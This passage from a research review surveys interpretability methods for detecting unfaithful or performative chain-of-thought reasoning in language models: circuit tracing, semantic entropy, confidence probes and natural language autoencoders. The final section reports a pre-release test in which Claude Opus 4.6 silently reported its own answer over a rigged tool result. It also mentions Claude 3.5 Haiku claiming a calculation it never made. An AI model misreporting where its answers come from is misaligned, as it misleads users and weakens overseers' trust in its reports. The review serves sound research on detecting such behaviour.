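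The detector CIE-Scorer checks for a mismatch between what the model wrote and what its circuits did. It first picks a few important tokens in each sentence, where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed what followed. It traces circuits only for those tokens and turns each sentence's circuit into a vector. It then compares these vectors, and the links between sentences, with a second set that represents the written text. The further apart the two are, the more likely the reasoning is to be unfaithful.

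Shen and colleagues ran this method on Llama 3.1 8B with the transcoders from CRV. The method classified 69% to 78% of the chains correctly across four sets of questions, covering logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. A language model that judged only the written text scored 53% to 74%. CRV ran out of memory on two of the sets and scored 68% and 63% on the others. It did worse than the language model judge on the mathematics questions, so CRV's statistics don't seem well suited to finding unfaithful reasoning.

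Picking tokens cut peak memory by about half compared with CRV. The detector also carried over between some subjects. One version trained on biology did as well on logic as one trained on logic. But when either the training or the test subject was mathematics, most cross-subject scores were less than half of those from training on the test subject.

The two kinds of unfaithful reasoning were also associated with different mismatches. Post-hoc reasoning was associated mainly with a mismatch between individual sentences and their circuits (correlation 0.58), and spurious chains mainly with a mismatch in how the sentences connected (correlation 0.61). If this result holds up, it would be a first sign that circuit tracing can distinguish types of unfaithful reasoning as well as detect it.

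The detector's results call for caution for two reasons. First, the people who labelled the chains could see only the text, so Shen and colleagues trained the detector to match readers' judgments of which reasoning looks unfaithful. A chain with a hidden backward calculation, like Claude's, could easily pass as faithful. Second, the vectors that represent the written text are averages of the model's activations, so the detector compares two views of the model's internal activity. Training pushes these views apart for any chain that a person marked as unfaithful, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that the model did one thing and wrote another.

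### Shallow graphs and wrong answers

A study of question answering suggests that the shape of a graph could reveal some shortcuts. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B passages from a search and questions whose answers required combining several of them. For each of three question sets, they drew graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, while those of wrong answers were shallower and more fragmented, with influence concentrated on a few tokens. A classifier based on these graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model whether its own answer was right.

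Guo and colleagues think that the wrong answers often come from passages that match the question only on the surface. If so, those answers are shortcuts, and we would expect their paths to be short. To try to correct this, they strengthened attention within the question and weakened attention to the passages in the early layers, then strengthened the question's influence in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6% on 667 questions whose passages mixed helpful and unhelpful material. However, they seem to have used the same questions to design the change and to test it.

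The labels again record only whether an answer was correct, this time as judged by another language model. Nobody checked which correct answers came from shortcuts, or whether their graphs were shallow too. If they were, depth would indicate how the model produced an answer, but if only wrong answers had shallow graphs, depth would indicate error.

The depth of a graph also depends on the tool used to draw it. Ameisen and colleagues traced one prompt about capital cities with two kinds of transcoder. The average path had 3.7 steps when each transcoder covered a single layer and 2.3 when features could write to many layers. On a similar prompt, the single-layer version produced a seven-step chain of features that were all for Copenhagen, which the other version merged into features in the first layer. The length of a path therefore may not match the number of steps the model took, because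 a graph can repeat the same idea or leave out real steps.

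## What uncertainty signals reveal and what they miss

Measuring a model's uncertainty takes much less work than tracing its circuits, and it often requires only the model's output. If a model is guessing because neither a calculation nor a stored association favours one answer, it should spread its probability over many answers of the right type and give different ones when asked again. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, give the example of the capital of France. A model that has learned the fact answers "Paris" every time, while one that hasn't might answer "Naples", then "Rome", then "Berlin".

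A model can show little uncertainty even when it doesn't know the answer. A shortcut based on a name can make it confident about someone it has learned nothing about. A prompt can also have a default answer, as when GPT-2 XL called an invented person, Balo Windhair, Canadian, and the model may then repeat the same guess every time.

A model that has worked out an answer can also appear uncertain. It may word the answer in several ways, and a measure that compares exact strings counts each wording as a different answer. A calculation can also leave several candidates. GPT-J gave high scores to numbers 10 away from the correct sum, so repeated sampling might produce 85, 95 and 105 for the same problem. The shared last digit suggests a calculation, but a measure of uncertainty would count these as three unrelated numbers.

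### From token probability to semantic entropy

Given a question x, the probability of an answer s with tokens s₁ to sₙ is the product of the tokens' probabilities:

P(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × p(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Long answers get low probabilities because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Researchers therefore often use the average logarithm instead:

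mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | x, s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 has a total probability of 0.72 and a mean log-probability of about −0.16. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) that averaging log-probabilities has worked fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification.

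Both versions still count different wordings of the same answer as separate answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" could each get a third of the probability, leaving none for any other city.

Semantic entropy avoids this by counting meanings. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and use another language model to group them. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of the answers that express it, and the entropy is:

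SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c | x). Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2:

SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all ten are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same objection with an example of five identical wrong answers, which semantic entropy would treat as reliable.

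The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them. If a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 80% and another 20%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the first to 94%. The chance that ten samples all agree on that answer rises from 11% to 55%, although nothing inside the model has changed. Consistent with this, Simhi and colleagues found more high-certainty errors in Mistral models at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1 in *HACK*.

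### What semantic entropy detects

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biomedical questions and school mathematics. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691, and a probe on the model's final activations scored 0.687.

They designed the measure to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details, such as the random numbers used for sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, the correct protein variant, and sometimes KRAS G12D, an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for a different group of errors.

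This definition depends on both how an answer was produced and whether it is true. The correct answer about sotorasib may come from the same process as the incorrect one, but only the incorrect one counts as a confabulation. The test labels recorded only whether answers were wrong, so a lucky guess with high entropy counted as a false alarm, and a well-learned misconception with low entropy counted as a miss. In both cases, the entropy may have correctly indicated how the answer was produced.

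Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not address confident, systematic errors, which they attribute to different mechanisms. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It scored 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones, 0.115 against 0.060, but the difference was too small to be useful. Semantic entropy was therefore a poor detector of errors on these questions, though not necessarily a poor detector of recall.

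Grouping the answers can also go wrong. When LLaMA 2 Chat 70B gave the launch date of a television service, some answers included the full date and others only the year. The grouping step separated them, which made the model look uncertain about a fact it had right.

### Estimating the entropy from one pass

Sampling several answers to measure semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as answering once. Kossen and colleagues trained linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from a single pass through the model. They recorded the activation at the last token of either the question or one answer, then sampled ten more answers and calculated their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high- and low-entropy groups and trained the probes to predict each question's group. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, which is an advantage over most probes.

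Probes at the end of the answer identified high-entropy questions with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes at the end of the question did only slightly worse, which means that much of the information is available before the model writes anything. Some of the highest scores are misleading because the biomedical set contained many yes-or-no questions. Answers to these can have few different meanings, so a probe could do well by recognising the question format.

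Kossen and colleagues ran a better test by giving Llama 2 7B the same trivia questions with and without a passage that contained the answer. The passage raised accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data included no passages, so they must depend on something besides the question's topic or format.

These probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions, and better when they didn't, but they did not match full semantic entropy. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) later reported the same performance as full semantic entropy with 41% fewer samples on average. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines semantic entropy with token probabilities and reports that consistent, confident errors are still difficult to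 identify.

How much that weakness matters depends on the model. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson et al., 2026) compares semantic entropy with a correctness probe on trivia questions. Semantic entropy did better for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813) and Ministral 8B (0.823 against 0.750). The two tied for Gemma 3 4B, and the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). Many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had an entropy of zero, but the correctness probe could still tell some of them apart. Even a perfect semantic entropy probe could not, because it would give all of these answers the same low score.

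Phillips and colleagues also considered a system that answers only when its uncertainty is low. For Ministral on biomedical questions, entropy-based measures could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused almost every question. Adding the correctness probe helped, and generally improved error detection across their tests. Like other correctness probes, though, it could be recognising hard questions.

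### Errors made with high certainty

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has learned correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model answered correctly in every one of several attempts, put them in a new setting, such as a message from a child who wants help with a school project, and collected the cases where the answer became wrong.

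One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, the study used the cut-off that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the certain side of the cut-off. Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. About 20% of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty on errors was no lower in Gemma 2 27B than in Gemma 2 9B.

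These confident errors seem to be more than the noise expected from any imperfect measure, because they often recur on the same questions. The researchers compared the confident errors from two settings. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the questions that produced a confident error in either setting did so in both. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by less than 4%.

Ignorance doesn't explain these errors, because the model could retrieve the fact when asked plainly. But the study does not show how the model arrived at the wrong answers. In one setting the model answers as Bob, a student who only needs to pass a test and is less clever than his friend Alice, so a wrong answer might suit the character. The model also made confident errors in response to the child's message, which gives it no such reason to be wrong.

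### A confidence signal after the answer

Token probabilities come from the process that selects the answer. Neuroscientists call this kind of confidence first-order because the same signal drives both the choice and the confidence in it. Second-order confidence comes from a partly separate evaluation of the choice. Researchers at Google DeepMind compare the difference to that between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

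The researchers argue that a purely first-order system could not detect its own errors, because it always gives its chosen answer the highest score. I think this claim is too strong, because a system could still flag its best answer as probably wrong if that answer had a probability of only 0.2. A fairer test is whether a model's confidence contains information that its token probabilities lack.

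Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions and then rate its confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in its ratings, while the activation at the line break right after the answer explained 38%.

The activation at the line break after an answer cannot reflect the request for a rating, because the request comes later and a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. The model must therefore evaluate its answer before anyone asks it to. To test whether the rating depends on this evaluation, the researchers took the activation at the line break after a low-confidence answer and inserted it after a high-confidence one. The rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had much less effect. Intervening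 at the token just before the answer, where the model selects the answer's first word, did not change the rating.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same signal helps the model find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and got 75.5% right. It then judged each answer and gave a second one, which raised accuracy to 79.2%.

The line-break probe predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of token probability, stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. The gap was wider among wrong answers, at 0.958 against 0.715. Token probability alone did no better than chance at predicting which errors the model would reject (0.481), as one would expect if the verdict came from a separate evaluation.

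These scores measure agreement with the model's verdict, and the model approved most of its errors. Stated confidence (AUROC 0.74) was also no better than token probability (0.76) at predicting whether the first answer was true. A second-order signal can therefore contain new information without better predicting whether an answer is true.

The second answers are more relevant to where an answer came from, because a model that can correct an error probably has the fact stored, whereas an error it cannot correct is more likely to be a guess. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural signals scored 0.475, no better than chance. The probe's advantage remained after controlling for how often the model got each question right in 20 random attempts, so question difficulty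 does not fully explain it. An AUROC of 0.614 is still weak, but the probe did better on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, scoring 0.774 against 0.568 for the behavioural signals.

### Patching the signal

To find out whether the model uses the signal, Kumaran and colleagues disrupted its view of the answer and then restored one activation at a time. They measured its ability to detect errors by a standard index of sensitivity:

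d′ = z(share of right answers approved) − z(share of wrong answers approved)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so d′ is zero if the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. In 1,000 trials, replacing the answer's tokens with averages reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activation at the line break in layer 30 brought it back to 0.89:

(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74% recovery

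Restoring the answer's last token in an earlier layer recovered about 100%, so the information seems to form at the answer and then pass to the line break.

However, error detection hardly changed when the researchers replaced the line break's activation with an average and left the answer intact. Replacing the last answer token's activation in layer 27 the same way reduced d′ to 0.82, and replacing both reduced it to 0.31. The two positions therefore appear to hold overlapping copies of the signal, and removing only one would have made it look unimportant.

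The experiment's design limits what the signal can reveal about an answer's origin. Gemma read its answer back in a new prompt, so the activations came from reading the answer, not producing it. Gemma could also judge answers it had never given. For wrong answers written by GPT-4o, d′ was 2.57 for plausible ones and 5.08 for absurd ones, compared with 1.67 for Gemma's own answers in the main experiment. The signal seems to reflect how well an answer fits the question, and a lucky guess could fit as well as a recalled fact.

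### Whether the answer and the confidence share circuits

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a model's uncertainty comes from largely the same parts of the network as its answers. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models on five question sets that mostly tested factual recall. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict, from the final layer's activation at the end of the question, what share of the answers would be correct.

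They then corrupted the subject of a question and restored activations one at a time, as in the causal tracing that Saynova and colleagues used. If the answer and the confidence share circuits, each restoration should bring back the same proportion of both:

(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

An activation that recovers half of the lost probability of the correct answer should also recover half of the lost confidence, as estimated by the probe. In most cases, this rule explained more than 60% of the variation in the probability of the correct answer.

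The researchers also switched off whole attention or MLP layers one at a time. Layers that mattered more for accuracy tended to matter more for the probe, and this relationship was stronger than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set. But it typically explained only about a third of the variation, and switching off a whole layer can damage a model's general language ability.

Some of this overlap is unavoidable because the probe reads the final activation, which the model also uses to produce the first word of its answer. Almost anything that changes the answer will therefore change the probe's input, so the overlap is less surprising than its absence would be.

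The two groups measured different kinds of confidence, so their findings don't conflict. The probe in *SCIURus* makes its prediction before the model produces an answer, while Gemma's stated confidence comes afterwards and can reflect the finished answer. The earlier signal looks more promising for identifying an answer's origin because it depends on the process that produces the answer. However, errors in that process could also affect the probe's prediction. Teplica and colleagues suspected that in some cases where the model was confidently wrong, the probe was tracking the process that led to the wrong answer.

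### What uncertainty says about origin

It is hard to test whether uncertainty separates computed answers from improvised ones, because researchers sometimes define a guess by its instability. PRISM, for example, labels a completion as guesswork if it appears for only one of several wordings of the prompt. A measure of disagreement between answers would do well on such labels almost by definition.

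Invented names provide a more independent test, since a model cannot recall facts about someone who does not exist. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* includes 42 famous and 42 invented athletes. Semantic entropy, calculated from five answers per name, separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.83 across four models. Measures of how widely activity was spread inside the model before it answered reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.98.

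This comparison is a little unfair to semantic entropy, because the smallest model probably improvised many of its answers about the famous athletes too. It did not answer correctly all five times for any of them. Semantic entropy was better than the spread of activity at separating right from wrong answers about these athletes. It scored up to 0.87, while the spread of activity did no better than the entropy of the first token. Familiarity indicates whether the model might have something to recall, and semantic entropy indicates whether it gives the same answer consistently.

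High entropy is therefore better evidence about origin than low entropy. Suppose half of a model's answers are improvised, and that 40% of the improvised answers and 90% of the others stay the same when someone asks again. The chance that an answer is improvised is then:

if it changes: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 86%

if it stays the same: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

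These rates are invented, and real rates will vary with the model and the questions. Some questions have several right answers, so an answer that changes may still come from recall.

A stable answer about a familiar name is more likely to be recalled than stability or familiarity alone would suggest, but the model could still be using a cue in the name as a shortcut. To find out, researchers would have to change the cue, for instance by giving a famous author a name from another country, and see whether the answer changes.

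## Answers settled before the written reasoning or the tool result

A model may settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning that seems to lead there. If it then keeps writing as though it were undecided, the text is performative reasoning. Studies of this behaviour can easily run together three claims that need different evidence. Suppose a model writes a long chain of thought about a multiple-choice question and finally chooses B:

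- The answer was decodable early if a probe could predict B from the activations near the start.
- The model had committed early if it would have chosen B when made to stop there, and had no other answer still in play.
- The later text played no part if changing or removing it would have left the answer at B.

A probe could detect a slight leaning towards B that further reasoning might easily have reversed. A model that has committed to B may still depend on the later text, because checking the working could reveal a mistake.

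None of these claims shows where the answer came from. The model may have recalled B, worked it out while reading the question, or guessed. The answer can be sound even when the model wrote the steps afterwards to fit it.

### Reading the answer before the model states it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used questions from MMLU-Redux (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. The first was a probe applied to the activations up to that point. The second was forced answering, which cut the reasoning short and made the model choose at once. The third was a text monitor, Gemini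 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet. The monitor could reply "N/A", which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

Plain linear probes did little better than chance. They read one token at a time, and no single token is likely to hold the answer at every point in a long text. Attention probes, which take a weighted average over all the tokens so far, did much better. In a simple form, the average is:

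aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σ exp(q·hₛ)

pooled activation = Σ aₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the activation at token t, and q is a vector trained to give informative tokens more weight. The probe turns the pooled activation into a probability for each of the four options.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues summarised the difference as a performativity rate, which compares how fast accuracy rises along the chain of thought:

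performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

The rate is high when the probe is right from the start, because its accuracy has little room to rise while the monitor's accuracy climbs as the text reveals the answer. The rate is close to zero when both accuracies improve together. The researchers also calculated the rate with forced answers instead of the probe.

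| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, which had a substantial rate even on the hard questions. But a low rate does not rule out that the model had its answer early, because a probe that stayed ahead of the monitor by the same margin throughout would score zero.

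One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer right for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

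Boppana and colleagues attribute the difference between the two question sets to recall, which is enough to answer most MMLU questions. Results from smaller models support this explanation. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which has less stored knowledge, the probe's accuracy on MMLU began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 therefore probably recalled many of the answers it settled early, even though its written reasoning made them look like the result of deliberation.

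### Backtracking and changes of mind

Reasoning models often write that they should reconsider, or announce a sudden realisation. To find out whether such passages are performative too, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Reconsiderations and realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these responses and 4.5% in the rest.

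The researchers conclude that backtracking usually reflects real uncertainty, and their abstract says that it occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Backtracking occurred at 4.5% of steps in those responses and at 2.0% of steps in responses where the prediction stayed steady, which is too small a difference to support that wording.

The link also holds only for whole responses. On MMLU questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write that it was reconsidering if the probe's prediction had shifted within the previous ten steps. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers counted. Backtracking is therefore a sign that a question was hard for the model, but not a reliable sign that its answer changed at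 that moment.

Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. On the easier questions, most of the written reasoning evidently did little to improve the answers.

### Whether the later text matters

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested commitment more directly. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They left out questions the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. They call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, that jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest.

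Scalena and colleagues found that a Gemma 4 model often reached the boundary after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The model mattered more than the difficulty of the questions, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered a great deal. Much of this disagreement may be due to the different questions used, since Scalena and colleagues had removed the easy ones, on which performative reasoning is most common.

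Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to five and asked for the answer again. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers there. In the other they kept the whole text and changed only numbers after the boundary. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs in the first condition and 95% in the second. With 50% changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72%. They call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

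This wording is too strong as well. The comparison was uneven, because the model could still read the intact reasoning before the boundary when the later numbers were wrong. Even so, more than a quarter of the answers changed at the higher level of corruption. A model that checks its work and finds no mistake will also keep its answer, but the check is still useful because it might have found a mistake on another problem.

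Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked at the last token before the reasoning starts. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models questions with two possible answers and built a probe from a difference of averages:

w = average activation before a final "yes" − average activation before a final "no"

The more closely a new activation aligns with the direction w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Its AUROC was at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and for judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether statements about sports were plausible. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The probe predicted the model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. Gemma 2 2B got only 77% of the anachronism questions right, yet the probe predicted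 its answers with an AUROC of 0.997.

Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning in cases where the model had been right. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. A model can therefore have an answer ready that it doesn't need written reasoning to give, and still change it when the text argues for a different one.

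The researchers also pushed the model towards the wrong answer by adding a multiple of w to its activations while it wrote. This flipped answers more often than pushing in a random direction. Sometimes the model invented a premise to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. The invented premises are a clear case of reasoning steps fitted to an answer. But the researchers applied the push at every token the model wrote, so the test shows that w influences the answer but does not show that the model's state before the reasoning had already fixed it.

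### The final answer or the next word

A chain of thought that weighs several candidate answers has to name them. Just before the model writes a name, its activation must contain the information needed to write it. So when the next word is the final answer, a probe trained to find the final answer could be detecting only the next word.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used puzzles with several candidate answers to separate the name a model is about to write from its final answer. They took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe on these activations to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). Results for Llama 3.1 8B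 were similar.

A probe could read the final answer only shortly before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was no better than chance sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before. Someone who saw only the 86% figure could wrongly conclude that the model had already settled on its answer.

These puzzles require several steps, so there may have been no early answer to find. Han and colleagues got the reverse result on MMLU, using Qwen3-8B and an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They tested points where the next option letter in the text was not the final answer, and compared each probe with always picking the most common letter. The probe for the final answer beat this baseline by about 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had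 mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the final-answer probe picked the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time.

The second experiment supports the finding that MMLU answers are often readable early. It differed from the first in model, task, probe and choice of tokens, so Han and colleagues cannot say which difference reversed the result. They recommend testing both targets at the same token before treating a readable answer as a decision.

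To test causation, they also nudged activations along the direction a probe had found. This changed none of 400 final answers, even in a check where it should have worked, so they draw no conclusion from it. In an exploratory test, they took the activation before one candidate's name and inserted it before another's. The model then wrote the first candidate's name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. This suggests that the next word and the eventual answer can be largely separate, although it does not show when the model commits to an answer.

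### Answers that form during the writing

On school mathematics problems, small models seldom have the answer early. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its reasoning and asked for the answer. It was right 1.5% of the time before any reasoning, 2% after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with its complete reasoning. Of the problems it eventually solved, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step, and a model with 7 billion parameters could answer 4.1% of those it solved.

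Garcia also found that when a chain of correct steps ended with a line stating a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5-3B repeated the wrong answer 63% of the time, the 7-billion-parameter model did so every time, and a 32-billion-parameter version almost never did. An experiment that corrupts the end of a chain may therefore measure only where the answer is written. In the test by Scalena and colleagues, the numbers after the boundary may include restatements of the answer, so some of the changes they saw could have come from the model copying an altered number.

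In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence about when intermediate results form. They gave models short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?" and trained linear probes to read the value of each variable at every token and layer. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its reasoning, the best probe read B with 50.5% accuracy and A with 17.9%. While the model wrote out the steps, accuracy rose to 100% for B and at least 97% for A. Eight other models showed the same pattern.

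In one version of the task, the problem also defined a variable irrelevant to the answer. No probe predicted this variable's value with more than about 44% accuracy at any point, so the model may never have computed it.

The researchers then replaced activations with ones from a different problem. This could change the final answer to the other problem's answer when done at the equations in the written reasoning, but had little effect when done at the original question. Each result depended mainly on the most recent equation containing the values used to compute it. For instance, when the model wrote that A = 1 + 5, it took the 5 from the line where it had just written B = 5. These answers are computed, and they depend on intermediate values held in the written steps.

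This conclusion reverses that of an earlier version of the paper, which concluded that models solve the single-step parts of a problem before they start the written reasoning. The paper was first posted as a preprint in December 2024, and the final version was published at the EACL conference in March 2026. In the final version, no sum used to train a probe appears in its test, so the probe can't succeed by memorising sums. If the earlier tests lacked this safeguard, the change could be because the first result reflected the probes' memorisation more than the models' computation.

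Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion to controlled arithmetic, and they gave the models examples of the expected format. Still, their result fits the weak early probes for logical deduction and Garcia's findings. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) likewise found that activations usually contain little information about the reasoning more than a couple of tokens ahead, except in tasks with a regular pattern. Models seem to settle answers early mainly when recall or a quick judgment is enough, and writing out the reasoning is usually part of the calculation when an answer requires several dependent steps.

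### The tool result that Claude passed over

A model can also settle on whether to call a tool, such as a program that runs code, before it writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that linear probes could often predict this decision at that point. Changing the activations along the probe's direction altered some of the decisions, while changing them along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task altered none.

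Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found a case in which the model had its answer ready before a tool ran. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the test. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. Its instructions told it that users could not see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

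Claude had computed the correct answer itself, but it didn't tell the user this or mention that the tool had returned a different result. The user had asked for the result of running code and would naturally assume that 491 was that result. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a misleading impression of where its cosine answer came from, but it had improvised that answer and claimed a calculation that it apparently never made.

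To investigate, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a description in English. It consists of two language models. A verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. A reconstructor sees only that description and tries to recover the original activation. The researchers train the two together to reduce the average error:

error = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

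Here h is the activation, AV(h) is the verbaliser's description, and AR turns the description back into an activation. To do well, the verbaliser has to include information about the activation in its description. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable or truthful English, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text. The finished models recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

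The descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that number instead of using the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch at that point, not that it had planned to deceive.

The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude was still reading the problem. When Claude wrote the answer, it drew on both this earlier result and the tool's output, which had activated a feature for numbers ending in 92, but the earlier result had more influence. This confirms that Claude computed 491 before it called the tool and that the calculation affected its answer. The tool's output still had some influence, so Claude had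 not simply stopped taking in new information. The graph provides no evidence about the references to deception.

### Descriptions with invented details

Natural language autoencoders often get details wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, one description got the general subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors are typical and that the share of false claims did not fall during training. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for recurring themes and confirm anything important by another method, as they did in the tool case.

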